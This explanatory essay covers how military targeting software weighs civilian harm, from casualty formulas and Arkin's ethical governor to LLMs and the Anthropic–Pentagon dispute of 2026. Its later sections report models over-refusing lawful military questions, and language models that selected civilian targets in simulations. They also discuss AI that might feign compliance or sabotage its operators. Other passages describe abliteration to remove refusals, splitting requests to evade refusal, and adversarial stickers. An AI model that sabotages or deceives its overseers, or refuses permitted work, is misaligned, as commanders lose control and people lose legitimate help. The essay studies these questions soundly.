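Suppose planning software compares two attacks on the radar beside the apartment block. Option A is to strike now, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and kills 12 civilians on average. Option B is to strike after most residents have left for work, which kills one civilian on average but succeeds with probability only 0.6, because the radar may move. The commander has set the value of destroying the radar at 100 points.

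If each death costs *w* points, A scores 90 − 12*w* and B scores 60 − *w*. The scores are equal when 11*w* = 30, so the software selects B if *w* is above about 2.7.

| Setting | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians ignored | 90 | 60 | A |
| Weight of 1 per death | 78 | 59 | A |
| Weight of 5 per death | 30 | 55 | B |
| Limit of 15 deaths | 90 | 60 | A |
| Limit of 5 deaths | Ruled out | 60 | B |

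A weight of 2.7 is not very strict, since it lets a certain success offset about 37 civilian deaths. B would score below zero, the score for calling off the attack, only if the weight exceeded 60.

A program with only a limit of 15 deaths would choose a plan that kills 14 people and succeeds 91% of the time over one that kills nobody and succeeds 90% of the time, which conflicts with the duty to take feasible precautions. A weight avoids this problem, but anyone who can raise the value of the target can reduce the weight's effect. If the commander rates the radar at 1,000 points, the weight needed to select B rises to about 27. A designer who wants to protect the residents could use both, with a limit to exclude the worst plans and a weight to choose among the rest.

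Neither encoding caps the deaths in a whole campaign. A hundred strikes that each kill four people would all pass a limit of five deaths per strike. An average also doesn't show the worst case, since 12 expected deaths could mean a near-certain 12 or a one-in-ten chance of 120.

The model's assumptions can matter as much as the weight. Suppose the armed force can try option B a second time if the first attempt fails, with the same odds. The chance of success rises to 0.84 and the expected deaths to 1.4, so waiting scores higher at any weight above about 0.57. A programmer who left out the second attempt would make the immediate strike look much more necessary than it was.

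### Who sets the numbers

In the US armed forces, political leaders and senior commanders set the thresholds, and trained analysts produce the estimates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes the method in detail, though a classified version has since replaced it.

Analysts first confirm that someone has positively identified the target. They then look for civilians and protected objects that the weapon could harm, and consider whether another weapon or method of attack would spare them. If not, they estimate the casualties. The commander judges whether the harm would be excessive and whether the decision has to go to a superior.

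Much of this is geometry, starting with a circle wide enough to cover the effects of almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. If no civilian object lies inside it, the analysis can usually stop. Otherwise, analysts try smaller circles, which assume a particular bomb or a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb has buried itself. They usually count people only if the smallest circle still reaches a civilian building.

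The casualty estimate is the product of four numbers: the floor area, the share of the building inside the circle, the usual number of occupants per 1,000 square feet, and a casualty factor. Suppose the apartment block has 20,000 square feet of floor, a quarter of it inside the circle. At eight residents per 1,000 square feet, 40 people are at risk. If the building touches only the outer half of the circle, the casualty factor is 0.25 and the estimate is 10 casualties. If part of it lies in the inner half, the factor is 1 and the estimate is 40. Moving the aim point by a few feet could therefore cut the estimate by three-quarters, although the danger to the residents would hardly change.

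The Joint Chiefs told analysts never to present the casualty estimate as a precise count. The estimate leaves out weapon malfunctions, secondary explosions, and passing cars and pedestrians whose presence nobody can predict. The instruction also notes that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, which no casualty formula can correct.

A strike in Mosul in March 2017 shows how much an estimate can miss. A US bomb aimed at two snipers set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The officer who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside, according to military documents cited by Defense Daily.

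Until 2018, commanders compared the estimate with a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes this as the number of civilian casualties an operation could cause without approval from senior leaders. A strike above the value could still go ahead if a superior agreed. In the radar example, a cut-off of 5 would send option A up the chain of command, whereas a software limit would remove it.

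The values varied with the war and the target. US commanders used a limit of 30 in Iraq in 2003. For much of the Obama administration, the value was zero for most targets, far below the limits that *+972*'s sources reported in Gaza. Peter Gersten, a retired air force officer who helped lead the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that he had sometimes asked General Lloyd Austin for a value of 15, and that Austin left the decision to him "100 times out of 100". Having to ask may still have discouraged weaker requests, but a limit that is raised on request protects civilians much less than a strict limit of the same value.

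A spokesman said the Pentagon dropped the values in 2018 because it found them neither effective nor useful. But Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, argued that harm falls when commanders set low values. The retired general David Deptula argued that a value of zero prolonged the war and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Good records of predicted and actual deaths would help test both claims, but Marc Garlasco, who selected targets for the 2003 Iraq war, said the military did not compare the two and that he had worked from old census figures.

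The US military still estimates civilian casualties, although it no longer uses the cut-off values. A syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) includes a casualty worksheet. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has cut the staff who might learn from mistaken estimates. In May 2026, the DoD Inspector General (2026) published an evaluation of the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm. The evaluation found that the cuts had left the United States unable to protect civilians adequately in conflict zones, The Intercept (2026) reported. Senior officers had advised Hegseth against the cuts, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), though the Pentagon may restore part of the programme.

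### The ethical governor, step by step

The best-known attempt to build protection of civilians into an armed robot is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his group at Georgia Tech developed with US Army funding. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes it as a component between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. The name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe bounds.

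The governor receives a proposed action, such as bombing a convoy, along with sensor data, mission boundaries and outside intelligence. The sensor software must attach a level of certainty to each identification, and the operator sets the minimum certainty before the mission. The governor turns this information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is near a medical facility", and updates them each time the robot proposes an action.

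It then checks the statements against two sets of rules, prohibitions and obligations. The prohibitions come from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement, which are the orders governing when forces may attack. The obligations come only from the rules of engagement and specify what the robot must attack. One prohibition in the prototype applies when the robot has identified a target near a cultural landmark.

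The permission rule has three parts:

- the identification must be certain enough
- every prohibition must be false
- at least one obligation must be true

The robot therefore holds fire unless its orders require an attack. This is stricter than the law, which allows many attacks that it does not require. The robot also holds fire if designers omit an obligation to attack. But if they omit a prohibition, for example on attacking a column of refugees that soldiers have joined, the governor has no rule for blocking the attack.

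An action that passes these checks goes to the proportionality routine. The program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries each position from which the robot could release it. It discards positions that would break a prohibition, estimates the deaths and damage from the others, and keeps the least harmful. If the harm is still too great for the target's importance, the program tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot does not fire.

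The prototype used a table to limit collateral damage according to a target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. It allowed none at level 1 and even "high" damage at level 5. The researchers invented these values for their demonstration. The governor combines strict prohibitions with this rough weighing of harm against necessity. If an officer rated the radar at level 5, the table would no longer protect the apartment block, and its residents would depend on a separate prohibition.

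When the governor blocks an attack, it notifies the operator and the planning software, which can look for another plan. If the robot recognises that a target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor signals friendly forces to take the person prisoner.

### Overrides, responsibility and adaptation

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a design that makes it easier to stop an attack than to force one. A single operator can immediately stop the robot from firing. Forcing it to fire against a prohibition requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and a superior. The operator must first read an explanation of each rule the attack would break and tick it off. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. The paper also suggests that designers might be wise to leave out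 the option to force an attack.

In the proposed logic, an override flips the governor's decision, so "do not fire" becomes "fire" and vice versa. This is dangerous for a stop button, because if the governor withdraws permission just as the operator presses stop, the flip restores it. Arkin and colleagues also describe the stop as setting permission directly to "false", which avoids the problem.

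Before the mission, a companion module called the responsibility advisor checks the operator's authorisation and training date. It then displays the mission's obligations one at a time, and any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. The operator accepts each one and types a name to take responsibility. The record would help investigators establish who accepted which rules, but not whether the operator understood them.

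Another module, the ethical adaptor, changes the robot's behaviour in response to the harm it causes. In a version that Arkin and Patrick Ulam described in 2009, the adaptor raises a number called "guilt" when an attack causes more collateral damage than predicted. As the number passes set thresholds, the robot loses access to its more destructive weapons and eventually to all its weapons. The number cannot fall during the mission, so the adaptor can only make the robot more restrained. The adaptor can correct for an underestimate of harm only after there are victims, and only if the robot's sensors can count them.

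### What the simulations tested

Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated drone carrying missiles and 500-pound bombs. In one scenario, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The control software proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as cultural property. The scenario followed a 2006 case in which US forces declined to bomb a Taliban gathering at a funeral.

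In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that would avoid structural damage to both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. By the researchers' figures, the bomb damaged structures within 500 feet and could harm civilians within 2,000 feet. A building just over 500 feet away would still be well within the radius for civilian harm, so the result depended heavily on how the program counted people indoors.

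These simulations showed that the rules worked as intended when the governor received correct facts. They did not test whether the system could distinguish fighters from mourners using a real camera, because that information was built into the simulation. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that reliable identification was beyond existing technology in most situations, though they expected machines eventually to do better than people. The simulations also did not compare civilian deaths under the governor with those caused by human crews.

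The test of the responsibility advisor was even smaller. An experimenter posed as a new user, and the software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The test did not show that the display would change a soldier's decision. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use the architecture.

Nallur (2020) points out in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that the designers of rule-based governors must choose the rules in advance, so the system may have no good response to a situation they did not foresee. Even simple contradictions between rules can make its behaviour hard to guarantee. Nallur also notes that constraints can reliably exclude specified actions and make it possible to identify which rule excluded them. This makes them better suited to a short list of clear prohibitions than to the whole law of war.

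### Blocking only the clearest cases

In a 2018 article on "minimally-just" autonomy, the Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott proposed a system that only stops attacks on protected symbols such as the red cross, on protected sites, and on people who signal surrender. It does not decide what to attack, and an armed force could add it to an ordinary guided missile as well as to an autonomous weapon.

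This avoids much of the difficulty of Arkin's governor, because the software does not have to decide that a person is a legitimate target or calculate proportionality. If it misses a red cross, the weapon does what it would have done without the software. The main new dangers are that it may block a lawful attack that other lives depend on, and that crews may check less carefully because they trust it.

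False alarms could still make the system unpopular. Suppose an armed force plans 1,000 strikes, one of which would hit a marked ambulance, and its detector recognises 90% of real symbols but wrongly reports a symbol in 2% of the other strikes. The detector has a 90% chance of saving the ambulance, but it also blocks about 20 other strikes. A commander who sees about 20 false alarms for each real one has an incentive to switch it off. If the weapon can wait, the force can reduce the number of strikes blocked by mistake by having a person review each alarm.

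The larger limitation is that most civilians carry no symbol. The system might recognise the soldier's white cloth beside the radar, but it would protect the families in the apartment block only if someone had added their building to its list of protected sites.

### Measuring ethical performance

The *ASIMOV* programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The agency announced seven contracts in December 2024, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024). ExecutiveGov reports that the benchmarks are for the people who test military systems. In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller compares the benchmarks to technology readiness levels, the scale engineers use to rate a technology's maturity.

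ASIMOV is a 24-month programme, and most of what DARPA has published about it concerns its aims and contracts. A good benchmark could expose a weapon that works well in empty desert but fails beside an apartment block. A benchmark that combined both results in one score could mislead buyers, because a munition that spared civilians in 99 easy cases and killed them in the one hard case would score 99%.

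DARPA's In the Moment program, launched in 2022, deals with decisions on which experts disagree. It began with battlefield triage, in which medics choose whom to treat first. Researchers try to match an algorithm's choices to those of particular human decision-makers, then study whether people become more willing to delegate to the algorithm.

Some results are public. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Brian Hu and colleagues tested open language models on 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness and whether a patient's conduct should affect priority. Written instructions could steer the models towards different attributes, and combining several weighted answers brought their choices closer to the target attribute. In 2025, Bharadwaj Ravichandran and colleagues described ALIGN, software for steering language models with such instructions, and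 tested it on triage and opinion surveys.

Matching a model to a chosen set of values is useful, but an armed force could match one to a harsh commander as easily as to a careful one. Success at triage is also weak evidence of competence at targeting, because a medic wants every patient to live and has to ration care, while a commander deciding whether to attack the radar accepts some risk to civilians for a military gain.

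### Language models and rules of engagement

Language models can avoid the governor's dependence on hand-written logic. Rules of engagement are orders in ordinary language, full of exceptions and terms such as "hostile intent". A model can read them with a description of the scene, then explain which rule seems to apply. It may also recognise the refugee column that the governor's designers forgot. But a model has no short list of conditions that its developers could inspect to prove that it will never recommend a particular attack.

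Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested how three general-purpose models chose targets in 90 simulated crises. All three selected civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. The average number of civilian casualties the models accepted rose from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 later. Meta's Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Google's Gemini 2.5.

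Developers have since replaced these models with much stronger ones, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. The rise over time still matters for testing, because a model that follows the rules on its first decision may not do so on its twentieth. Because models differ, an armed force would also have to repeat the tests whenever it changed supplier.

A more cautious design would use the language model only to translate new rules of engagement into formal prohibitions, which a military lawyer would check and a conventional program would enforce. This would keep the governor's predictable veto and save much of the work of writing rules. It would still fail if the lawyer missed a mistranslation or the sensors supplied false information. A separate safeguard is to train the model itself to refuse some requests, which raises the question of whether a military system should refuse its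 operator.

### Sensors, proportionality and deception

The approaches have different weaknesses when sensors fail, when the law requires a judgement of proportionality, and when an enemy imitates protected people or places.

| Approach | Unreliable identification | Proportionality | Imitated protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| US casualty estimation | Assumes that someone has identified the target correctly | Gives a commander an estimate to weigh | Analysts may notice, given time |
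| Ethical governor | Holds fire below a set certainty | Uses a table set in advance | Blocks the attack unless two people override it |
| Minimal blocking system | Misses unmarked civilians | Does not attempt it | Very exposed, because it relies on symbols |
| DARPA's benchmarks | Could reveal failures, but not prevent them | Could test judgements against those of chosen experts | Depends on whether testers include deception |
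| Language models | Reason from descriptions that may be false | Can discuss it, but may be inconsistent | False text or symbols may mislead them |

Even an accurate classifier can be dangerous when fighters are rare. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 men in a district are fighters. A classifier that correctly flags 90% of fighters and wrongly flags 5% of civilians would flag 18 fighters and 49 civilians, so nearly three-quarters of the people it flagged would be civilians. A higher threshold would flag fewer civilians but miss more fighters. Better cameras can only partly solve the problem, because whether someone is a lawful target depends on what the person is doing as well as appearance. A farmer may carry a rifle to protect his animals, and a fighter may wear ordinary clothes.

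Surrender is harder still for software to recognise. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that this requires understanding people's intentions, which their movements alone may not reveal. Designers can reply that a robot in doubt can hold fire, move closer or ask a person. That is a good answer for a slow ground robot with a working radio, but a poor one for a munition four seconds from impact. An armed force can also restrict such munitions to the open sea and other places with few civilians.

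No sensor can measure proportionality, and Nallur concluded that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to judge it. The military advantage of an attack can also change within hours. A radar that is a valuable target in the morning may be almost worthless by noon if another unit has destroyed the missiles it guides. A necessity rating set before the mission would then permit too much harm.

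Supporters of calculation can answer that commanders already make such comparisons, often in a hurry and without writing them down, and that a number can at least be challenged. This is a strong argument for showing commanders the calculation, but a weaker one for letting software make the decision. For the radar, a program could report that striking now raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points and kills 11 more civilians on average than waiting. The commander would then have to judge that trade-off directly instead of leaving it hidden in a weight. A program can also safely reject any plan that both kills more civilians and is less likely to succeed than another, because no weight on civilian life could justify it.

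Opponents can exploit any protection they can predict. If software stops a munition from striking a roof marked with a red cross, a radar crew has a reason to paint one on its own roof. International humanitarian law forbids misuse of the emblem, and using it to kill or injure an enemy by deceit can be a war crime. But an armed force that hides radars beside apartment blocks may break these rules too.

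Sensors can also be fooled in subtler ways. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and made an image classifier misread it in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car. OpenAI researchers reported in 2021 that one of their vision models identified an apple as an iPod after they attached a paper label with "iPod" written on it. Later models may resist these tricks, but an enemy in war has good reason to look for new ones.

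Scholz and Galliott considered both deception and attacks on image recognition, and concluded that the case for their system still held. Their position is reasonable when a false symbol would only delay an attack, because the weapon can break off while a person compares the symbol with maps, earlier images and reports from the ground. The argument is less convincing when there is no time to check. Letting the crew override the veto would solve that problem but weaken the protection of real symbols. If repeated deception led the armed force to switch the veto off altogether, people in genuine ambulances would lose its protection.

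## Whether a military AI should refuse its operator, and who sets its limits

A munition built to obey will strike an apartment block if its commander orders it to, even with no radar or soldier nearby. A soldier who received the same order would have a legal duty to refuse. If a designer wants the machine to refuse too, somebody needs the authority to decide which orders it will refuse. The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was largely about how much of that authority a supplier may keep.

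### The soldier's duty to disobey

Soldiers must normally obey orders and may presume they are lawful. However, according to the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law, every combatant must disobey a manifestly unlawful order.

The best-known image of this exception comes from an Israeli military court, which wrote in 1958 that a manifestly unlawful order has something like a black flag flying above it. The case concerned the killings at Kafr Qasim in October 1956, when border police shot dead nearly 50 Arab villagers who were coming home from work after the start of a curfew they had not heard about. An American military appeals court used a plainer test in 1973, when it upheld Lieutenant William Calley's conviction for murders at My Lai, a Vietnamese village where US troops had killed hundreds of civilians. Calley said he had followed orders, but the court held that this was no defence if a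 person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known that the orders were unlawful.

The duty to refuse is deliberately narrow. It covers orders that leave no room for doubt, such as an order to shoot prisoners. A pilot who only suspects that a strike on the radar would kill too many residents for too little gain is expected to report that doubt rather than refuse.

The law puts the duty to refuse unlawful orders on people. Nobody can court-martial a munition, and a commander who uses one to massacre a family is as responsible as one who uses a rifle. A designer can give a military AI only the disposition that goes with this duty, which is to presume that orders are lawful and carry them out, but refuse those that are plainly unlawful.

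Even that is hard to copy, because a machine often has less information about its task than a soldier would. The police at Kafr Qasim could see that they were shooting people on their way home. A language model that receives a set of coordinates labelled "command post" has no sign that anything is wrong, so an officer who wants its help with a massacre can simply leave out the incriminating fact. The officer can also divide the work into separate requests, such as listing the households in a district, matching them to addresses, and scheduling the munitions. No single request would alarm a human clerk either, but clerks could work out the purpose by talking to one another and reading the news.

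### Refusal as a check on atrocity

Mass killing has usually needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse, warn the victims or tell a journalist. At My Lai, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American soldiers and a group of villagers, and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked. An armed force that replaces its soldiers with obedient machines loses the people who might refuse or intervene as Thompson did.

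If an order needs 100 soldiers and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is about 0.6% (0.95^100). If 100 copies of one model replace the soldiers, the copies respond alike, so a 5% chance that the model refuses leaves about a 95% chance that they all obey.

Soldiers do not decide independently whether to obey an order. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse men who did not feel able to shoot the Jews of the Polish town of Józefów. According to Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), about a dozen of nearly 500 stepped forward at first, and the battalion killed about 1,500 people. Human refusal is therefore a weaker check than it would be if each soldier decided independently. Fear of looking weak kept many of the men from refusing, but it would have no effect on software.

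### The case for obedience

All this assumes that the model refuses only the orders it should. If it will not help to destroy a radar because families live next door, the people on a rescue aircraft that the radar detects may die. A commander can argue with a gunner who refuses or turn to another gunner, but another copy of the same model will probably refuse too.

A commander also cannot plan around an unforeseen refusal. A model may accept a request in one wording and decline it in another, and testers can try only a small share of the wordings officers will use under pressure.

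Another objection to letting a military AI refuse orders is that it undermines command authority. Armed forces answer to elected governments through a chain of command, whereas a private company's staff choose what a commercial model will refuse. This objection is serious when the lawfulness of an order is debatable, but it has little force against refusing a plain massacre, which no commander has the authority to order. It therefore supports a short list of refusals better than none at all.

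Refusing an order is also different from resisting the person who gave it. A commander can still use other means when a model declines openly, but a model that pretends to comply or locks the crew out has taken control of the operation, and nobody can correct it if its judgement is wrong. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude allows it to act as a conscientious objector but not to deceive or sabotage the people who oversee it. The constitution covers the company's general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

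### Warning, delay, logging and referral

Designers have options between obeying and refusing. The table shows how planning software could respond to the order to strike the apartment block.

| Response | What the software does | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Shows that about 40 people live there and no military target is on record | The commander confirms anyway |
| Delay | Holds the plan for ten minutes | The commander waits |
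| Logging | Sends the order and the warning to an inspector outside the commander's control | The residents die before anyone reads the record |
| Referral upward | Requires approval from a superior or a military lawyer | The superior gave the order, or the link is down |
| Refusal | Declines to produce the plan | The commander rewords the request or uses other software |

Although logging looks like the weakest of these options, it may lead officers to reconsider orders before giving them, if they expect an inspector to read the record. This works only if the commander cannot erase it.

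Referral is the closest substitute for a soldier's refusal, since it passes the decision to another person who can see more than the machine. The workload depends on how often the software refers a plan. If a headquarters produces 1,000 plans a day and the software refers 2% of them, a lawyer who spends 15 minutes on each needs five hours. At 20%, the work takes 50 hours, which is more than four lawyers can do in 12-hour shifts, and they would soon start to approve plans without really reviewing them.

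The right response also depends on the time available. Planning software that works hours ahead of a strike can refer an order to higher command with little military disadvantage, whereas a munition four seconds from impact can only follow a rule that somebody set earlier. A sensible design would warn and log in doubtful cases, refer serious ones, and refuse only when a person of ordinary sense could tell without legal advice that the order was unlawful. It should do all of this openly. A model that silently produced a poor plan would be worse than one that refused, because the crew would rely on the plan.

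### How often models refuse lawful requests

Commercial language models often refuse far more than such a design would. Jack FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, which builds models for armed forces, measured this in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026). They tested 31 public models and three military ones on legitimate military questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. The model that refused most often rejected 98.2% of the questions outright. Depending on the model, between 0% and 21.3% of answers avoided the question without openly refusing.

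EdgeRunner benefits from the finding because it sells an alternative to these public models. The 98.2% figure comes from a single, atypical model. The test used only legitimate questions, so it measures only the harm refusals do. Measuring their benefit would require a matching set of manifestly unlawful orders.

Refusal rates are high partly because models can react to alarming words instead of harmful purposes. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed this in *XSTest* (2023) with harmless questions, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them. Newer models do better on such questions, but military work is full of words like "kill" and "destroy". Models also selected civilian objects as targets in Drinkall's simulations. A model can therefore refuse a medic's question about blast wounds and still accept an unlawful target with a bland label.

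FitzGerald and colleagues also removed refusals from a military version of an open OpenAI model, using a technique called abliteration. It builds on work by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who found in 2024 that refusal in many models depends on a single direction in their internal activity. Engineers compare the model's activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction that separates the two, and edit the model so that it can no longer use that direction. The share of questions the model answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its scores on other military tasks fell by 2% on average. Anyone with a model's weights, its internal numbers, can make such an edit.

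### What Anthropic restricted

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was more about contract terms than refusals, although the two issues became mixed together in court. The fullest public account of the facts is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), her ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

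US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, had access to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its commercial ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those terms in place, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

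Both prohibitions were contractual restrictions that Anthropic could not enforce technically. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts or how the department used the model, so it might never have known if an officer had connected Claude to a weapon in breach of the contract. Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the tool could not block anything. The company also could not alter or shut down a deployed model. To change Claude's behaviour, it had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before accepting.

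Anthropic also trains Claude to follow certain values and to decline certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service. The agency was not using Claude Gov, but the incident shows that a lawful government user can run into a refusal that nobody intended.

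### "Any lawful use" and the ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, as part of a strategy that stressed speed.

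Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei opposed lethal autonomous warfare on the grounds that Claude could not yet do it reliably and that mistakes could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

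Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence. It is hard to reconcile designating the company a risk with treating it as indispensable.

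Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments like the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company. The war with Iran, in which US forces reportedly used Claude to propose targets, began the following day.

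Formal designations followed in early March under two statutes. Section 3252 of the military code lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agency heads a similar power over information technology. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the papers, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

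### The Pentagon's reasons

Michael set out the department's case in a four-page memorandum of 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, that the company wanted an approval role in military decisions, and that it had become hostile in the press. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies that operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, based on media reports in the court record.

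The government presented no evidence of how Anthropic could disable a deployed model, and by August it had largely dropped the claim. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the operation, and Michael identified no step the company had taken to stop it.

Michael bases his claim about an approval role on a meeting of 4 December 2025, at which he says Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a prohibition. If that is accurate, it is the strongest fact in the department's favour, because an officer facing an incoming attack cannot wait for an executive to answer the telephone. But the call would have been a way to relax a prohibition that would otherwise have applied.

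### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising its views, in breach of the First Amendment. Her main evidence was the government's conduct. Officials had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security a few days before they declared it a threat. They kept negotiating with it afterwards, and by spring several agencies were working with it on Mythos, a newer model. Lin thought nobody would treat a company this way if they really expected it to sabotage its software.

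Lin also held that the designation did not fit Section 3252. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Congress passed it with hostile foreign suppliers in mind. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings are opaque. It still argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic, but she found that this distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism.

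The government also failed on procedure. It gave Anthropic no chance to respond before the penalties took effect and had no record of considering milder measures. Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors went beyond what Section 3252 allows. Lin rejected one of the company's broader arguments, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another AI vendor, and simply doing so would have raised few of these problems.

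### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the department

Congress assigned challenges under the 2018 act to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having a court manage military AI supplies during a war. On 25 September, the court ruled for the department by two votes to one.

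The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies on a broader definition than the one before Lin. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" requires no bad motive and that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

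On this interpretation, Anthropic's inability to reach deployed models was not enough for it to win. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon needs new versions because it cannot use systems that stay "trapped in amber". The majority noted that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The argument over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models that shut down and cause operations to fail.

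The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, which is conduct that a buyer may act on. It found any failure to give advance notice harmless, because Anthropic later received the department's reasons, responded to them, and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June. The judges also accepted Hegseth's choice of a clean break over a slow inquiry into each contractor's use of Claude. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), they wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks.

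Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She read "manipulate" in light of the neighbouring terms "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only subversive acts by deceptive means. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and in advance. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) stresses her warning that the majority's approach makes a risk of any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the department dislikes. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case, but the majority's approach is indeed broad. A drone maker whose software prevents take-off near airports also controls its product in a way that denies a function.

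The word "extract" need not imply malice, which gives the majority's interpretation some support. The majority's reasoning about training is also stronger than its reliance on the contract, because training can make a model decline a task when a crew needs it, while a clause that forbids a use doesn't change the software. But the Pentagon could test each new version before fielding it, and Lin had noted that the record contained no explanation of why such tests would be inadequate.

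### Where the appeals stand

The two rulings can coexist because they concern different statutes, and the appeals court said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The rulings conflict more directly over motive, since Lin saw retaliation for speech where the majority saw a failed negotiation. This is partly because Lin was also judging the president's and Hegseth's public orders of 27 February, which attacked the company's politics, and a ban that reached far beyond the Pentagon's own software.

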